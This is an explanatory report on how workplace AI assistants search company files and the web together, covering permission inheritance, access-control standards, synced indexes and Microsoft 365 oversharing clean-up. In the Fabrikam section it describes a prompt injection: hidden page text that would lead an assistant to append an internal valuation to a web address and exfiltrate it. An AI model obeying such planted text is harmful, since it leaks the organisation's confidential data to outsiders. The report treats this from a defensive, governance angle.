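# AI assistants that search both company files and the web: permissions, access control and data governance

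## How an AI assistant answers from company files and the web

A workplace AI assistant takes a question in ordinary language, retrieves relevant documents or web pages, and writes an answer from what it finds. Many organisations now use assistants that can answer a single question from both the organisation's own files, mail, chats and records (private retrieval) and the public web (web retrieval). For example, a buyer at a furniture chain can ask how a supplier's new prices compare with the current contract and get an answer based on an internal spreadsheet and the supplier's website. Microsoft, OpenAI, the AI search company Perplexity and the workplace search company Glean all sell such assistants.

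Searching company files and the web together is fairly new. Perplexity's customers had to search their uploaded files and the web separately until the company launched Internal Knowledge Search in 2024, according to Neowin's *Perplexity introduces Internal Knowledge Search and Spaces*. When OpenAI added company knowledge to ChatGPT in 2025, users had to turn the feature off to search the web, according to OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*.

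Combining internal and web search in one assistant changes the security problem, because the assistant handles private material and outside traffic in the same conversation. A separate internal search engine can show an employee the wrong file but has no connection outside the company, while a public search engine receives whatever the employee types but cannot open the company's files. With a combined assistant, the company has to decide which internal content each employee may see, what private information may leave in web searches, and what the assistant may do in response to text from outside.

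### Retrieval-augmented generation

Every such assistant is built on a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Developers train the model on a large body of writing that stops at some date and does not ordinarily include a customer's files. On its own, the model therefore has no access to what the sales team agreed last Tuesday, and its knowledge of public facts becomes outdated. Parekh (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Web Search*, suggests testing this by asking Copilot for the name of Seattle's new professional hockey team. With web search off, Copilot relies on its training data and may give an outdated answer.

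Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around the problem by fetching relevant text and giving it to the model along with the question. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* describes a RAG engine as one of Copilot's two most important components. Microsoft calls tying an answer to retrieved material "grounding".

The process begins with the prompt: the words the employee types, plus any file or link the employee attaches.

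The assistant then chooses which sources to search. Administrators and users can limit the choice beforehand by switching web search on or off or by picking a source from a menu. Within those limits, the assistant chooses based on the wording of the question. In Microsoft's example, an employee asks for a document that a coworker wrote last week, and Copilot searches the company's data and sends nothing to the web.

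To search private material, Copilot uses Microsoft Graph, the interface to a customer's mail, files and chats, and an index that finds text by meaning as well as by exact words. A search for "takeover" can therefore find a memo that contains only the word "acquisition". Microsoft's *Semantic index for Copilot* explains this method. To search the web, the assistant writes a short query, separate from the prompt, and sends it to a search engine. Copilot sends its queries to Bing, and ChatGPT may do so too, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*.

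One question can set off several searches, and one search can use the results of another. For example, if an employee asks Copilot who their manager is and what public information exists about that person, Microsoft says Copilot finds the manager's name in the company's data and then sends it to Bing as the text of a public search.

The assistant now places the retrieved passages in the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from. Microsoft says the prompt and the retrieved data are sent together to a language model in its Azure cloud. The product's standing instructions, the employee's question, a snippet of an internal memo and a paragraph from a stranger's website then form one sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part starts and train the model to respect the marks, but the model has no separate channel for commands. Many of the security problems with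 these assistants stem from this step.

Last, the model writes the answer and the assistant adds citations so the reader can open the file or page behind a statement. Copilot also has a Sources button under the answer that, according to Microsoft, shows the exact query sent to Bing.

### The Fabrikam question

In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an employee writes that the company is considering acquiring Fabrikam, a fictional firm, and asks for a summary of Fabrikam's finances and business strategy. Copilot searches the files, mail and chats that the employee has access to. It also sends two queries to Bing, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". The answer has two sections, headed "From your company's data" and "From the web".

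Control is possible at three places in this exchange.

Copilot can reference only work content that the user already has authority to open, according to Microsoft's *What information does copilot use to answer my prompt*. Suppose the deal team keeps its valuation of Fabrikam in a restricted folder. When a team member asks about Fabrikam, the part of the answer drawn from company files should include the valuation figures, but Copilot should answer the same question from someone in marketing without using them.

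**Information sent in the query.** The queries include the target's name, although neither contains the word "acquisition" and Microsoft removes identifiers for the user and the customer organisation before sending a query. A single search for a firm's financials is unremarkable, but several searches on its debts, its patents and the merger rules in its home country could reveal a bid to anyone who saw them together. Security specialists call this the mosaic effect. Parekh lists merger diligence among the uses that need care, because the prompt itself may disclose non-public details.

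An administrator can switch web search off for chosen users or groups, and users who still have it can switch it off themselves. Parekh also recommends combining two older tools, sensitivity labels and data loss prevention (DLP). A sensitivity label is a mark on a file or message, such as "Confidential", that other controls can read. DLP rules detect sensitive content and block or log its use or transfer. Together, these tools let a company keep Copilot from processing its most sensitive files and from using them for web queries.

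The web part of the answer draws on pages that Fabrikam, its rivals or anyone else may have written. Some of those pages will be wrong. Worse, some may contain a prompt injection, which is text that someone places in a prompt, document, message or web page and that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. For example, a page about Fabrikam's finances might contain, in text too pale for a person to notice, an instruction to find the company's internal valuation and append it to a web address. If the assistant did so and then opened the address, the site's owner would receive the figure. Such a transfer of private data to an outsider is called exfiltration.

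Administrators can exclude up to 1,000 domains from Copilot's web grounding, according to a Microsoft notice that the IT firm itelio reposted in *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Such a blocklist helps only against sites that somebody already distrusts. OpenAI says in *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* that it uses testing, monitoring and layered safeguards against prompt injection, but that these do not eliminate the risk.

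### Accounts, permissions and connections

Methods much older than AI assistants control who can open the valuation folder. An access control list (ACL), attached to a file or folder, lists the people and groups who may open it. Under role-based access control (RBAC), administrators grant abilities to roles, such as "finance analyst", and assign people to those roles. A role's abilities make up its permission set. In a large ChatGPT workspace, for example, an administrator can remove web search from one role and keep it for the others.

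Single sign-on (SSO) lets each employee use one company login for many applications. A central identity provider checks the login and can use a standard called SCIM to create, update and remove accounts and groups in those applications. When an analyst leaves the deal team, an administrator can change one group in the identity provider and have SCIM update the applications. OpenAI extended this arrangement to its developer platform in September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

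An assistant from an outside supplier also needs access to the files. With delegated access, a user authorises an application, usually through the OAuth standard, to read a source in the user's name. For many ChatGPT apps, the employee signs in to an account that already has access to the material and reviews the permissions the app requests, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. Other apps use a connection that an administrator manages. Where each employee signs in individually, the assistant can apply permission inheritance, the rule that it may retrieve for a user only what that user may already open.

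Access depends on all of these checks. OpenAI treats the provider's approval, the OAuth scopes (the kinds of access the user or administrator has granted) and ChatGPT's own action settings as separate, and changing one does not automatically change the others. An employee might be unable to reach the Fabrikam valuation because their role excludes the Google Drive app, an administrator has disabled the relevant action, they never connected their Drive account, or the folder's ACL leaves them out. If the assistant is blocked or returns too much, an administrator has to work out which check is responsible.

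An assistant can connect to a source in two ways. A live connector searches the source system when the user asks a question. A synced index is a searchable copy of the source's content and permissions, which the assistant's provider builds in advance and holds. Morales, in *Google Drive Connector*, describes a Perplexity product that offers both: a standard search that uses Google's own search interface at query time, and a "high-precision" search over files that Perplexity has indexed. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores*, Gemini Enterprise customers must also choose whether to leave data in the source or ingest it.

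A copy of a company's files can support better search, but someone has to keep it consistent with the original. To match Google Drive's permissions, the software firm DataRobot needs read access to a customer's groups, user directory, file metadata and a feed of Drive activity that shows changes in sharing, according to its *ACL metadata hydration and enforcement*. OpenAI has moved away from such copies for ChatGPT. On 16 October 2026 it announced the retirement of the connectors administrators had used to sync company content, and it now directs customers to live apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams.

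### How four products combine the two searches

Microsoft has replaced Copilot's separate Work and Web tabs with a single button, Work IQ, which controls whether Copilot may reference mail, files, chats and meetings. The button is on by default for people with the paid licence, and Microsoft says web information is included alongside the work data. An employee who asks about Fabrikam therefore gets an answer that draws on both without having to choose a source, unless someone has switched web search off.

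ChatGPT keeps company search and web search more distinct. According to OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, Company Knowledge is now a plugin that searches the supported sources available to the employee, and ChatGPT may use it even when the employee has not asked for it by name. Web search is a separate function with its own switch. OpenAI says that when an employee has selected connected sources, ChatGPT may prioritize them and search the web only if they don't contain the answer, which would keep some questions off the web. However, OpenAI also says that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its web queries, so the two functions are not fully separate.

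Perplexity lets the person asking choose which sources to search. Its help pages list four settings, which are Web, Org Files, Web + Org Files, and None. The organisation's files come partly from a shared repository that feeds Internal Knowledge Search and that every member can access, according to Perplexity's *Introduction to Organization Admins*. Administrators can also let any member add files to it. If a colleague uploaded the Fabrikam valuation there, everyone in the company could access it, even if the original folder was restricted. But when employees connect Google Drive individually, Perplexity says that Drive's file permissions still apply.

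Glean automates the mixing of sources the most. By default it combines company knowledge, web knowledge and what the language model learned in training, and selects the most relevant for each question. A user can limit a single question to company sources or the web, or exclude both, but the web options appear only if an administrator has enabled web search. Glean also adjusts results to a person's permissions and past activity, so two colleagues who ask the same question about Fabrikam may get different answers. Permission inheritance should produce such differences, but they make a leak harder to spot because a different answer is not in itself a sign of a problem.

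### Four positions on where protection should lie

Vendors, administrators and security researchers disagree about which of these controls matters most. Some favor inherited permissions, where the assistant searches with only the employee's own access rights, because the company has already decided who may open what. Others reply that those rights are often wrong because of oversharing, meaning access wider than the owner intended, such as a salary file open to the whole company. They want the company to correct access and label its files before it turns the assistant on. A third group sees the web connection as the main danger and would limit which queries go out and which pages come in, or cut the connection for sensitive work. A fourth group favors information-flow control, in which the system labels each piece of data by who may read it and how far to trust it, and checks the labels before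 every action. The system would then block any web query containing a figure from the Fabrikam valuation, even if the model had written one.

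## The case for giving the assistant each employee's own permissions

Microsoft, OpenAI and Glean all build their assistants on permission inheritance. A company's file stores, mail systems and chat tools already record who may see what, and the people who set those permissions knew the files and the staff far better than an assistant's supplier can. On this view, the assistant should leave each employee's access unchanged.

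Giving the assistant each employee's own permissions avoids the need for a separate set of access rules inside the assistant. Somebody would have to keep those rules consistent with the existing permissions on every company file, and each mismatch would either leak a document or hide one from a person who needs it. Using the employee's permissions also limits the damage from an attack. Even if a prompt injection takes control of the assistant, it can leak only the company files that the employee can open, whereas an assistant with access to every file could leak them all. In a company with a lot of oversharing, however, one employee may already have access to many files.

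Suppliers let customers remove some access. OpenAI allows administrators to block whole shared drives in Google Drive, limit ChatGPT to chosen sites in SharePoint (Microsoft's file-sharing system), and exclude emails with certain sensitivity labels. These controls are coarse. The Google Drive ones cannot exclude a single folder, file or user, so Google's own permissions still determine access at that level.

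### One request, link by link

Suppose Ana, an analyst on the deal team, asks ChatGPT for the latest Fabrikam valuation, which is in a restricted SharePoint folder.

Ana first signs in through SSO, which establishes that whoever is typing controls her company account. If a thief has taken over her session, every later check will still pass, because those checks only test what Ana is allowed to do.

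SCIM has already supplied ChatGPT with her account and groups, which show that the company counts her as an employee and a member of the deal team. But SCIM also copies mistakes, so if she left the team in March and nobody updated the group, every application that relies on it will still treat her as a member. Perplexity offers SCIM only to organisations with 50 or more seats, so some small companies have to do without it.

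Ana's role determines whether she may use the SharePoint app, not which files she may open. An administrator can easily leave an app available by accident, because ChatGPT's ordinary roles have been additive since August 2026. According to OpenAI, a person with several roles keeps a permission if any one of them grants it, and "Off" denies access only through that role. Giving contractors an extra role with SharePoint switched off therefore doesn't remove their access to the app if their existing role still allows it.

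Ana then signs in to Microsoft and authorises ChatGPT to read SharePoint in her name. Microsoft issues a token, a string of characters that works as a limited key to her account. The token shows that Ana agreed and that ChatGPT's requests count as hers. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), the company encrypts stored tokens and keeps them out of prompts, so they never reach the model and an attacker has little chance of extracting one through a prompt injection.

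An employee can also connect a work account to the wrong place, such as a personal ChatGPT workspace. On request, OpenAI will block new connections of this kind for a company's verified email domain. It does not automatically disconnect existing ones, so the company still has to find those.

Since September 2026, a ChatGPT administrator has been able to set up one connection for a whole team, so that members don't have to sign in separately. According to OpenAI, the connected account then determines what a task can read. If that account belongs to the head of finance, a task that a junior colleague runs could draw on everything the head of finance can open, which is not what defenders of permission inheritance intend. To get the same protection, the company would have to create a separate account for the team and give it access only to files that every member may see.

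Microsoft checks access to the valuation itself only at this point, when it compares Ana's account with the permissions on the site, folder and file. If the folder's access control list wrongly admits the whole company, every employee will pass this check.

Finally, SharePoint returns the passage, which shows that Ana could open the file at that moment, and ChatGPT places a copy in the model's context. The file's ACL doesn't protect that copy. OpenAI keeps retrieved passages, like the rest of the chat, for as long as the workspace's retention settings allow, so Ana could lose access to the folder tomorrow and still have today's answer in her history. If she had asked in a shared channel, her colleagues could read the answer too.

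A file may be missing from search results for reasons other than permissions. ChatGPT's SharePoint search covers six file types and skips files larger than 100 MiB, so an administrator should check a missing file's format and size before widening anyone's access.

### Administrator consent

For an assistant from an outside supplier, Ana's own agreement is often not enough, because many organisations require an administrator to approve the application before anyone can connect to it. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* describes the procedure for Microsoft's systems.

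A ChatGPT workspace administrator first reviews a list of Microsoft permissions and the ChatGPT actions that depend on each one. An administrator of Microsoft Entra, the company's identity system, then signs in and checks that the request is for the right organisation and the genuine OpenAI application. The same person may hold both roles. The Entra screen has no checkbox for each permission, so the administrator can only accept or reject the whole request. To remove a required permission, the ChatGPT administrator has to go back and disable every action that needs it.

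Live SharePoint search in ChatGPT needs two permissions, Files.Read.All and Sites.Read.All. Despite the "All" in their names, both are delegated permissions, which let ChatGPT read only the files and sites that the signed-in user can access. A company that wants to keep ChatGPT away from certain sites can't use Microsoft's Sites.Selected permission, because OpenAI does not support it for live SharePoint search. The company must instead use an allowlist inside ChatGPT, so OpenAI, rather than SharePoint, enforces that one restriction.

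Approval in Entra does not change ChatGPT's own settings, and responsibility for the Google setup is split in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT administrator chooses which Drive actions are available, and a Google Workspace administrator separately decides whether to trust the app with the access those actions require. This split is a nuisance when something stops working, but a careless choice in ChatGPT does not by itself give the app access to the company's files.

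### Letting the identity provider broker access

Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) point out in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* that ordinary OAuth links two applications directly, and that the identity provider cannot see the link. If Ana gives an assistant access to a project tracker, the company's identity team can see that she logs in to both applications, but not that she has connected them. This gap matters more as employees connect more applications. Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* also describes "consent fatigue", in which people who constantly receive access requests start approving them without reading them.

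Parecki and colleagues propose a pattern called Cross App Access, which puts the identity provider in the middle:

1. Ana signs in to the assistant through SSO, and the assistant receives a token that identifies her.
2. The assistant sends this token to the identity provider and asks for access to the project tracker on Ana's behalf.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it signs a grant that names Ana, the assistant and the tracker's authorisation server, which is the part of the tracker that issues tokens.
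4. The assistant presents the grant to that server. The server applies its own rules and, if satisfied, issues an access token.
5. The assistant uses the access token to search the tracker as Ana.

With Cross App Access, Ana never sees a separate consent screen for the tracker, and the company can allow or forbid the connection from one place. The company can also stop her from linking a personal account by mistake, because she no longer chooses an account. Cross App Access controls which applications may connect to each other on her behalf, but it does not fix faulty ACLs, because the tracker's own permissions still determine which of its records she may read.

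Suppliers have adopted the pattern quickly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. In June 2026 MCP's maintainers declared its version of the pattern, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, stable. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. The first assistants and tools to use it included Anthropic's Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code, and the first sources included Asana, Figma and Linear. According to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, an administrator authorises a connector once and users then inherit access through their existing groups and roles. Anthropic made the feature generally available on 24 August 2026, according to WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026).

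Support is still incomplete. Anthropic lists ten connectors that companies can provision this way, including Slack and Notion, but Atlassian describes its own support as a private beta. Anthropic's feature supported only Okta as an identity provider at launch. On 10 November Okta announced that its products for AI agents would work with rival identity providers that support Cross App Access, such as Ping, Descope and Oracle, according to クラウド Watch's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026). The underlying specification, by Parecki and colleagues (May 2026), is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which may still change it.

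The strongest practical argument for a broker is faster revocation. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, when a company withdraws an employee's access at the identity provider, the change takes effect immediately in every connected client. The only available measurement suggests a short delay. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), an AI-written summary of a setup that combines Okta with Amazon's agent service, reports that Okta refused new requests about one second after testers removed a user, and that tokens already in circulation expired within five minutes. It also reports that the extra steps added about 0.6 seconds to a request that took about 30 seconds. These figures are second-hand, but a delay in revocation follows from the design, since a token usually works until it expires.

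### Live connectors and synced indexes

With a live connector, the source system checks permissions when someone asks a question. A synced index instead relies on its own copy of the permissions, which can be out of date. OpenAI's synced apps refreshed their content, group memberships and permissions every hour, according to the June 2026 edition of OpenAI's whitepaper. Someone who lost access to a folder just after a refresh could in principle have received passages from it for most of the next hour, and for longer if the next refresh failed.

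The index gives better search results than a live connector. Its supplier can divide documents into passages, compare them by meaning and rank results from several sources on one scale, while a live connector is limited to what the source's own search returns. OpenAI said that its synced apps found more relevant material than its live ones. It also said, on an earlier help page, that syncing made answers faster because ChatGPT did not have to query each source again. Live searches can also hit rate limits, because a source may restrict how many requests an outside application can send. These advantages of the index are plausible, but OpenAI published no measurements of them.

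A live connector is better than syncing for custody because it leaves behind only the passages that went into conversations. Administrator-managed syncing also required a privileged credential that could read across the whole collection. A thief who stole that credential could read nearly everything in the index, rather than just the files Ana can read if her token were stolen. As of June 2026, OpenAI's live apps worked with encryption keys managed by the customer, but its synced apps did not.

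OpenAI moved away from syncing in two steps. On 14 August 2026 it disabled the connections that individual users had set up and began deleting the synced data. It advised customers who still needed synced Google Drive content to switch to the administrator-managed version, which it retired two months later. OpenAI gave no reason in its release notes. ChatGPT customers now get more current permissions and have no copied index to worry about, and they depend more on the search engines inside Google Drive and SharePoint.

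### Copying permissions for 37 billion documents

Before OpenAI retired syncing, it had solved the problem of copied permissions on a large scale, using software from AuthZed, a company that sells authorisation systems. AuthZed says the system has processed more than 37 billion documents for ChatGPT, each with its own permissions, and serves a product with 5 million business users.

AuthZed's method is relationship-based authorisation. An ordinary ACL lists the people and groups who may open one file. A relationship-based system stores simple facts about how people, groups, folders and files relate to each other, and works out access by following the connections. In Ana's case it might store three:

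- Ana is a member of the deal team.
- The deal team can view the Fabrikam folder.
- The valuation is in the Fabrikam folder.

Under a general rule, anyone who can view a folder can view the files in it. To decide whether Ana may see the valuation, the software looks for a path from her to the file. When she leaves the team, an administrator or an automatic update deletes the record of her membership, and she loses access to every file in the folder at once. If the system instead stored a complete list of readers with each document, it would have to rewrite the list for every file in the folder.

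This flexibility mattered to OpenAI because each source has its own rules. A member of OpenAI's technical staff told AuthZed that some permission systems, such as Google Drive's, are fairly complicated and others simpler. AuthZed's software lets engineers describe each source's rules in a schema, a formal list of object and relationship types, without writing new authorisation code for every connector. The software also had to keep up with constant changes as employees created files, joined projects and altered sharing settings. OpenAI considered building its own system but bought one, partly to meet its launch schedule and partly because established solutions already existed.

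AuthZed published this account as a customer story, so it is promotional. It gives the number of documents but not how often a copied permission was wrong, or how long a change at the source took to reach the copy. The case shows that a supplier can reproduce other companies' permission systems for billions of files, but a customer could not have learned from it whether the copies were accurate enough for the most sensitive of those files.

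### Slack and the end of most outside indexing

A source's terms can also forbid the copy. In 2025 Salesforce, which owns the workplace chat service Slack, changed the terms under which outside software may read Slack messages. The new terms banned bulk export and lasting copies or indexes, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). They also restricted using the data in large language models.

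The change hurt Glean badly because its search across a company's applications had relied on indexing Slack. Glean could now search Slack only one query at a time, and only as well as Slack's own technology allowed. It told customers that the terms would make it harder for them to use their own data with the AI platform they chose. Salesforce said it wanted to improve privacy and security, but many in the industry suspected that it wanted to keep Slack conversations for its own AI products.

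Both explanations fit what Slack built. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* describes an interface that searches on behalf of a signed-in user and returns only what that user can access. Before an app can include private channels or direct messages, both an administrator and the user must agree, and the user can later withdraw consent. The app may pass the results to a language model as context for an answer but may not store or copy them or use them for training. This is a very pure form of permission inheritance, and it also leaves Slack in control of how well its competitors can search.

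Slack later clarified that these terms cover apps that outside firms distribute, not internal apps that customers build for themselves. It also added language on temporary caching and legally required storage.

Glean warned customers that connectors that only indexed Slack would become unreliable or stop working after 3 March 2026. Every customer who connects Slack had to set up live search, and a company can keep a long-term index only with a documented exception from Slack. Each employee now has to authorise Glean's Slack app. Until they do, they see only limited content, such as public channels. Afterwards, Glean also uses their own token to find messages in their private channels and direct messages.

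Relying on Slack's own search can make Glean's results worse. Glean can still rank the results and combine them with material from other applications, but it cannot retrieve a message that Slack's search has missed. Slack uses keyword search by default, which recognises "planning" as a form of "plan" but will not find a message about "profit" when someone searches for "revenue". Search by meaning is available only on certain paid plans, and only when the query is phrased as a question. "What is the status of project koho?" triggers it, while "project Koho status" does not. An assistant that writes terse queries, as many do for web search, will therefore get worse results from Slack.

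### Filtering before or after the search

Whoever holds the index must also choose when to apply the permissions. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual search procedure. The system converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds passages with similar numbers, ranks them again more carefully, and passes the best few to the model. Engineers call this top-k retrieval, where *k* is the number of passages. The system can remove forbidden passages before or after this search, and the order greatly affects what the user gets.

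Take a user who may open 2% of the passages in an index, and let *k* be 20. If the system finds the 20 best passages in the whole company and then removes the forbidden ones, the expected number left is

20 × 0.02 = 0.4.

If a user can open only 2% of the passages in an index, and the system retrieves 20 passages before checking permissions, the user will usually get nothing. The chance that all 20 are forbidden is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%. If the system filters first, it searches only the permitted 2% and returns 20 passages, provided that at least 20 exist. In an index of a million passages, this user could open 20,000, so there are usually enough.

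The figure of 0.4 assumes that permission is unrelated to relevance, so the user has the same 2% chance of being able to open each of the top 20 passages. The 67% also assumes that the passages are independent. Neither assumption holds in a real company. People mostly ask about their own work, and they can usually open the files it involves. If Ana asks about Fabrikam, she may be able to open 15 of the top 20 passages, in which case a late filter will do little harm.

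Someone outside the team may get worse results than the average suggests. Suppose a marketing employee asks what the company has published about Fabrikam. The 20 closest matches may all come from the restricted deal folder. A late filter will then remove every one of them, and she won't see a press release that she is allowed to read but that ranks 21st. A long document can also contribute many passages. If all 20 come from one file, the user gets all of them or none. The user still gets 0.4 passages on average, but the chance of an empty result rises from 67% to 98%.

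Permissions can be filtered before or after the search, and either order keeps forbidden text out of the answer as long as the filter runs before the model receives the passages. Filtering after the search makes the answer worse without exposing the files, but the problem is easy to miss because an assistant that finds nothing may tell the employee that nothing exists. Filtering only after the model has read everything is a much weaker safeguard, because secrecy then depends on the model not revealing what it has read.

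To filter first, the system needs either a list of everything the user may open or current permissions stored beside every passage, and both become harder to maintain as the collection grows. An engineer can compromise by fetching many more candidates than the model needs, checking each one, and ranking those the user may open. On the assumptions above, 1,000 candidates would leave about 20. A live connector avoids the choice of when to filter, because a source such as Slack searches only the user's own channels.

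### When someone changes jobs

If Ana moves from the deal team to marketing, the assistant can keep using the Fabrikam files in her answers until someone records the move in the identity provider, SCIM passes the new group membership to the other applications, and SharePoint applies it to the folder. With a live connector, the next search will then leave the files out. A synced index on OpenAI's old schedule might have taken up to another hour. A brokered connection whose access the company has withdrawn might work for a few more minutes, until its last token expires.

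These technical delays are short compared with the time it takes someone to record Ana's move, which may be weeks. Even if the group is updated promptly, she keeps access to any file a colleague shared with her by name, because that permission doesn't depend on the group. If she keeps her old ChatGPT role alongside her new one, she also keeps whatever apps the old role allowed, since roles are additive. An assistant that inherits her permissions perfectly will reproduce each of these errors.

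Defenders of inheritance can fairly reply that the permission errors predate the assistant and that Ana could always have opened the files herself. But she would have had to remember they existed and look for them. An assistant may bring up an old valuation when she asks an innocent question about a competitor, so permissions that did little harm while nobody used them begin to matter. Fast synchronisation can't solve this, because the permissions are wrong in the source system itself.

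### Copies that leave their permissions behind

Permission inheritance also depends on the file staying where its permissions were set. When an employee downloads the valuation from SharePoint and uploads it somewhere else, the copy takes on the access rules of the new location.

Every member can search Perplexity's shared repository, but files synced to a personal repository can be searched only by the employee who synced them, according to Perplexity. The same spreadsheet could therefore be searchable by one person or several thousand, depending on where an employee puts it. Perplexity also says that the setting that lets any member add files to the shared repository lets any member delete them.

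Perplexity lets administrators automatically admit anyone who logs in through SSO with an address at the company's domain. This is convenient for a large firm, but a temporary worker with a company email address could then reach the whole shared repository on the first day, without anyone having decided to give them access. A company that uses both automatic admission and the shared repository should store only files there that it would show to all staff.

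Since September 2026, ChatGPT members have also been able to share files from their Library with named colleagues or the entire workspace. Administrators can turn this off, but OpenAI says that doing so stops only new shares and changes to existing ones. Files already shared remain accessible. If the valuation is among them, restricting access to the original SharePoint folder will not protect it, and someone will have to find and remove the shared copy.

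## The case for correcting access and labelling files first

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch about inherited permission errors. An employee named Brenda asks Copilot to help with her goals for the first quarter. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. Although the sketch is fictional, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told John that he and his colleagues have seen many cases of AI agents showing staff important information they should not have seen. Zenity sells monitoring for such agents, and the article gives no figures.

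According to Bargury, companies designed their permission systems for people and counted on the effort of searching to discourage curious employees. An assistant removes that obstacle because each time an employee asks a question, it can search everything that employee is allowed to open.

People who want the company to correct access and label its files first still favour permission inheritance. Microsoft recommends such a clean-up for its own product, Copilot. A Microsoft blog post makes the argument under the heading "Governing AI Starts with Governing Access", and the company's deployment guidance calls oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

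### How files end up open to everyone

People rarely expose a salary file to the whole company on purpose. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a talk by two Microsoft employees (Ke and Minasyan, 2026), lists the common causes in SharePoint. An owner may set a site's privacy to "public", which opens it to all staff. Someone may share a site or file with a built-in group called "Everyone except external users", which contains the entire workforce. The company's default sharing option may be "everyone", so an employee who means to send a file to one colleague opens it to thousands.

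The fourth cause is broken inheritance. A folder normally inherits the permissions of the site that contains it, but an employee can give it its own permissions. If the HR department later closes the site to other departments, that folder can stay as open as before.

Old permissions also pile up after projects end, as Schafer (2026) points out in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*. Schafer's employer sells assessments of this problem.

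### The clean-up in order

Microsoft's clean-up uses SharePoint Advanced Management to report on sites and control access to them, and Purview to manage labels, DLP and audit records.

An administrator first looks for content that is open to everyone. Microsoft recommends starting with a report on site permissions and then running three narrower ones, covering the "Everyone except external users" group, links that work for anyone in the organisation, and "Anyone" links, which can also work for outsiders. Since August 2026, administrators have been able to list the individual files that a company-wide group can open, according to Microsoft's *New report on Everyone except external users*. This helps because a site's membership list can look correct even when a folder inside it is open to all staff. The consultancy EPC Group calls such files and folders the hardest problem in the clean-up.

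Purview can then show which of these sites hold sensitive data. A canteen menu that everyone can open needs no attention.

Microsoft advises administrators to contain the worst cases before repairing anything. This involves hiding the riskiest sites from Copilot, adding data loss prevention (DLP) rules for sensitive files, and checking the audit records to confirm that Copilot has stopped returning the content. Repairs can take weeks, and these temporary measures let the company use the assistant in the meantime.

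Next, the site owners review who has access. Microsoft explains that an administrator starts the review from a report, and the system emails each owner about the problem shown in the report. Owners take part because they know why people have access. Schafer warns that a company may have good reasons for sharing files across departments, and that removing access without knowing those reasons can interrupt legitimate work.

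Some sites have no owner, or an owner who never replies. Ke and Minasyan describe a policy that finds inactive and ownerless sites, contacts whoever is responsible, and archives the site or makes it read-only if nobody answers. Only archiving keeps Copilot from processing the files. Making the site read-only stops people from editing them but leaves them as readable as before.

The owners then remove unneeded groups and company-wide links, replace them with links for named people or groups, and repair broken inheritance. Once the permissions are right, the administrator lifts the temporary restrictions.

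The company also has to stop the problem from returning. Microsoft recommends restricting company-wide groups and "Anyone" links by default, requiring a label on each new site, and having Purview label sensitive files automatically.

Finally, the company gives the assistant to more people in stages, which Microsoft calls Pilot, Deploy and Operate. For customers with the standard E3 licence, Microsoft's pilot lasts two to four days. Administrators export a list of the 100 most visited sites and check them for permission problems and sensitive data. They then give Copilot to a few employees with access to low-risk content. Microsoft therefore allows a small pilot before the full clean-up, which is less strict than the slogan about governing access first suggests.

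### Controls on sites

Restricted Content Discovery hides a chosen site from Copilot and from organisation-wide search. It does not change permissions, so an employee who has a link or knows where to look can still open the files. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, a search from within the site still works, and Copilot in Word can still summarise a file the employee has open. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to reach search and Copilot.

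Until July 2026, employees could still find recently used files on hidden sites. Microsoft then removed this large exception, along with the Copilot buttons on those sites. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) stresses that the new version still leaves permissions unchanged.

With an older control, Restricted SharePoint Search, administrators instead list up to 100 sites that they have checked, and Copilot and organisation-wide search leave out the rest. In an example from Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, Alex, a marketing specialist, asks Copilot about budgets and gets information from a budgeting site that its owner never secured. Once the administrator turns on the control and leaves that site off the list, the same question returns nothing from it. Alex can still find files he owns, files colleagues shared with him directly, and files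 he has recently used.

Microsoft is retiring this list. Since 31 July 2026 no company has been able to turn it on, and it will stop working for existing users on 31 January 2027. *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (Microsoft, 2026) warns that Microsoft will not convert existing lists into the newer control, so content may become discoverable again if administrators do nothing. A company that used the list to put off correcting its permissions could then have overshared files appearing in search again.

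Restricted Access Control allows only named groups to open the files on a site. It overrides any wider permission on a file or folder, so if someone shared a file with all staff by mistake, only the named groups can open it. In late July 2026 Microsoft began enforcing the same limit in search results, so people outside the groups no longer see entries for files they can't open.

### Labels and rules on labelled files

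Besides marking a file, a sensitivity label can encrypt it and set what each reader can do with it. The important right for Copilot is EXTRACT, which lets a reader copy text. If Brenda can view an encrypted file but lacks this right, Microsoft says Copilot won't summarise it for her but can still give her a link. Whoever encrypted a file always has the right, so Copilot can use the file when answering that person.

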